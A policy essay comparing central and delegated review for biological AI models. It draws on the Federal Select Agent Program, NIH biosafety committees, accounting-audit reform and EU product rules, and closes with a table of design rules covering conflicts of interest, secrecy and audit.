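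Losing its NIH grants would cost a university far more than a $60,000 fine, but a penalty deters people only if they expect to face it, and NIH does not seem to have cut off an institution's funding because of a negligent committee. A fine of that size would probably be a stronger deterrent if an agency regularly imposed it. When the agency found one sham review, it could also recheck the reviewer's other decisions, which would make the consequences of getting caught more serious.

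Inspection would be easier for AI. If only ten or twenty organisations were qualified to review biological models, an agency could visit each one every year and recheck a random sample of its reviews, so none could count on a 90 percent chance of avoiding inspection.

### The case for central review

An agency that makes the decisions itself does not need to check whether a committee elsewhere has met. The Federal Select Agent Program seems to work this way. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), a study for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examined the programme as a model for regulating AI and found no sign that it delegated its core work to outsiders, although Hammond had criticised the CDC in 2007 for using contractors in its inspections.

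The federal programme does sometimes withdraw or refuse permission. From 2003 to 2016, it suspended or revoked the registrations of 10 organisations, and about 300 were registered in 2016. Between January 2014 and December 2021, its officials received 113 requests for experiments that might fall under special restrictions. Only 20 did, and the officials denied 8 of those because the experiments could have made a human disease harder to control. In 1987, chairs of biosafety committees said their committees rarely denied approval. The comparison favours the federal programme, because its 20 cases were among the most dangerous experiments in the country and most committees saw routine work, but a refusal rate of 40 percent is still hard to reconcile with automatic approval.

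Central review is slow and expensive for the people who need it. One official at a high-containment laboratory told Anderson-Samways and Acharya that a colleague faced a year's wait for registration. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, more than a fifth of researchers who worked with select agents said the rules affected their ability to collaborate, and about 40 percent had spent research money on required security upgrades. Anderson-Samways and Acharya found contradictory evidence on whether the rules had held back useful research.

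They also found that the programme copes badly with organisms nobody has made yet, because it regulates a list of known pathogens. This weakness would matter more for AI. Canada uses a list too, but it also requires laboratories to assess risks themselves and to get a licence for potentially dangerous work on new engineered pathogens. A regulator of biological models would need something similar, because a list of dangerous models would soon be out of date. It would also have to hire people who understand AI, which governments have found difficult.

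A central reviewer can be unfair as well as slow. NIH staffs its own committees to decide who may see certain human genetic data. Bloomfield and colleagues say that these committees can take months, that scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary, and that appeals are difficult or impossible. They therefore want guaranteed deadlines and an independent appeal for anyone who needs permission to use dangerous data.

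If serious errors are hard to spot, researchers' incentives conflict strongly with the public interest, or mistakes would be dire, Bloomfield would move oversight from a science funder to an agency more inclined to enforce rules. The riskiest biological models probably meet all three conditions. Most others meet none or only the first, and a central office that reviewed every model would have less time for the dangerous ones.

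### The case for delegation

The strongest argument for delegation is that the government does not have enough qualified people. Brundage and colleagues argue that private auditors can pay higher salaries, specialise and expand more quickly than an agency. Consumer safety testing grew this way. The mark of Underwriters Laboratories, a private testing organisation, now appears on 22 billion products a year. However, regulators often had to make testing compulsory before every manufacturer took part.

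Delegation also spreads power, whereas an official who controlled every model review could favour some developers or punish others for political reasons. Bloomfield thinks this danger is real in American science because he sees the Trump administration using research grants to influence whom universities hire and how they invest. A private auditor answers to other interests, but a developer who suspects political bias could at least ask for a second auditor.

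Local reviewers know things that a national office does not. *Know Your Scientist* proposes using that knowledge, and ABSA International wants NIH to strengthen local committees rather than replace them. The argument for local review is convincing for questions about people and laboratories, but weaker for questions about a model, which behaves the same way wherever it runs.

Some of the people who make these arguments would benefit if the arguments succeeded. ABSA's members staff biosafety programmes, and *Frontier AI Auditing* has several authors who work for organisations that evaluate AI. But the paper also calls for a body to oversee auditors, with standards approved by the government and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. It compares this body to the board that has inspected American accounting firms since the collapse of the energy company Enron.

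Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing the company and $27 million from consulting for it, so it had a lot to lose by objecting. The new board's inspections have not solved the problem. Inspectors have repeatedly found auditors who gave too little attention to detail or merely ticked boxes. But the board does look for such failures, which NIH does not do for biosafety committees.

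The two cases overlap more than they first appear to. European product rules let manufacturers declare most radio and electrical goods safe themselves, require an accredited outside body to examine the high-risk ones, and have officials make spot checks. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a similar division for pathogen data. Researchers would classify their own data using clear rules, local or regional committees would check the classification, and a national board would decide the most worrying cases. For biological models, this would mean central review for the few that could help cause a pandemic and delegated review for others that raise some concern.

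### Rules for delegated review

A government that delegates the review of biological models can design the system to avoid the failures of the biosafety committees. Some remedies conflict with each other. A strict ban on financial ties would exclude many of the few people who understand both biology and AI. Publishing a full review could tell a terrorist which model to download. The evidence for the remedies is also uneven, because the committees' history shows what went wrong more clearly than it shows which remedies work.

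| Failure | Design rule | Cost | Evidence for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactivity | Accredit a reviewer only while it can show recent, complete reviews, and make a named official responsible for them | Staff time; small reviewers may give up | Moderate. Australia requires a working committee for accreditation, but nobody seems to have compared its committees before and after the law |
| Conflict of interest | Let the regulator assign the reviewer and pay from a pool that developers fund; ban reviewers from consulting for the same developer | Developers lose their choice of reviewer, and experts lose income | Suggestive. Arthur Andersen shows the danger of large fees from one client, but GAO's undercover test could not show that payment makes reviewers lenient |
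| Secrecy | Publish each decision and the reasons for it by default; let the regulator read the full version and approve any redactions | Delay, and some risk of revealing trade secrets or dangerous abilities | Good evidence that voluntary openness fails: in 1987, GAO found that 9 percent of public-sector committees and no company committees encouraged open meetings. Little evidence that publication improves reviews |
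| Inconsistency | Write fixed rules for known dangers, decide new kinds of case centrally, and send the same test model to several reviewers | Fixed rules soon go out of date | Moderate. NIH and the University of Wisconsin read one rule differently, but nobody appears to have run the same-case test on biosafety committees |
| Weak audit | Recheck a random sample of reviews every year, repeat some of the tests, and impose fines large enough to match the odds of a check | Auditors' salaries, and competition for scarce experts | Strong on the arithmetic, weaker on practice: CDC inspectors missed serious violations at Texas A&M |
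| Easy exit | Bind every developer of a high-risk model by law, whoever pays for the work | A new statute, a burden on small developers, and a reason to move abroad | Strong. Of 40 private-sector committees that Hammond complained about, 17 left NIH's system without releasing minutes, while Australian law covers private laboratories |
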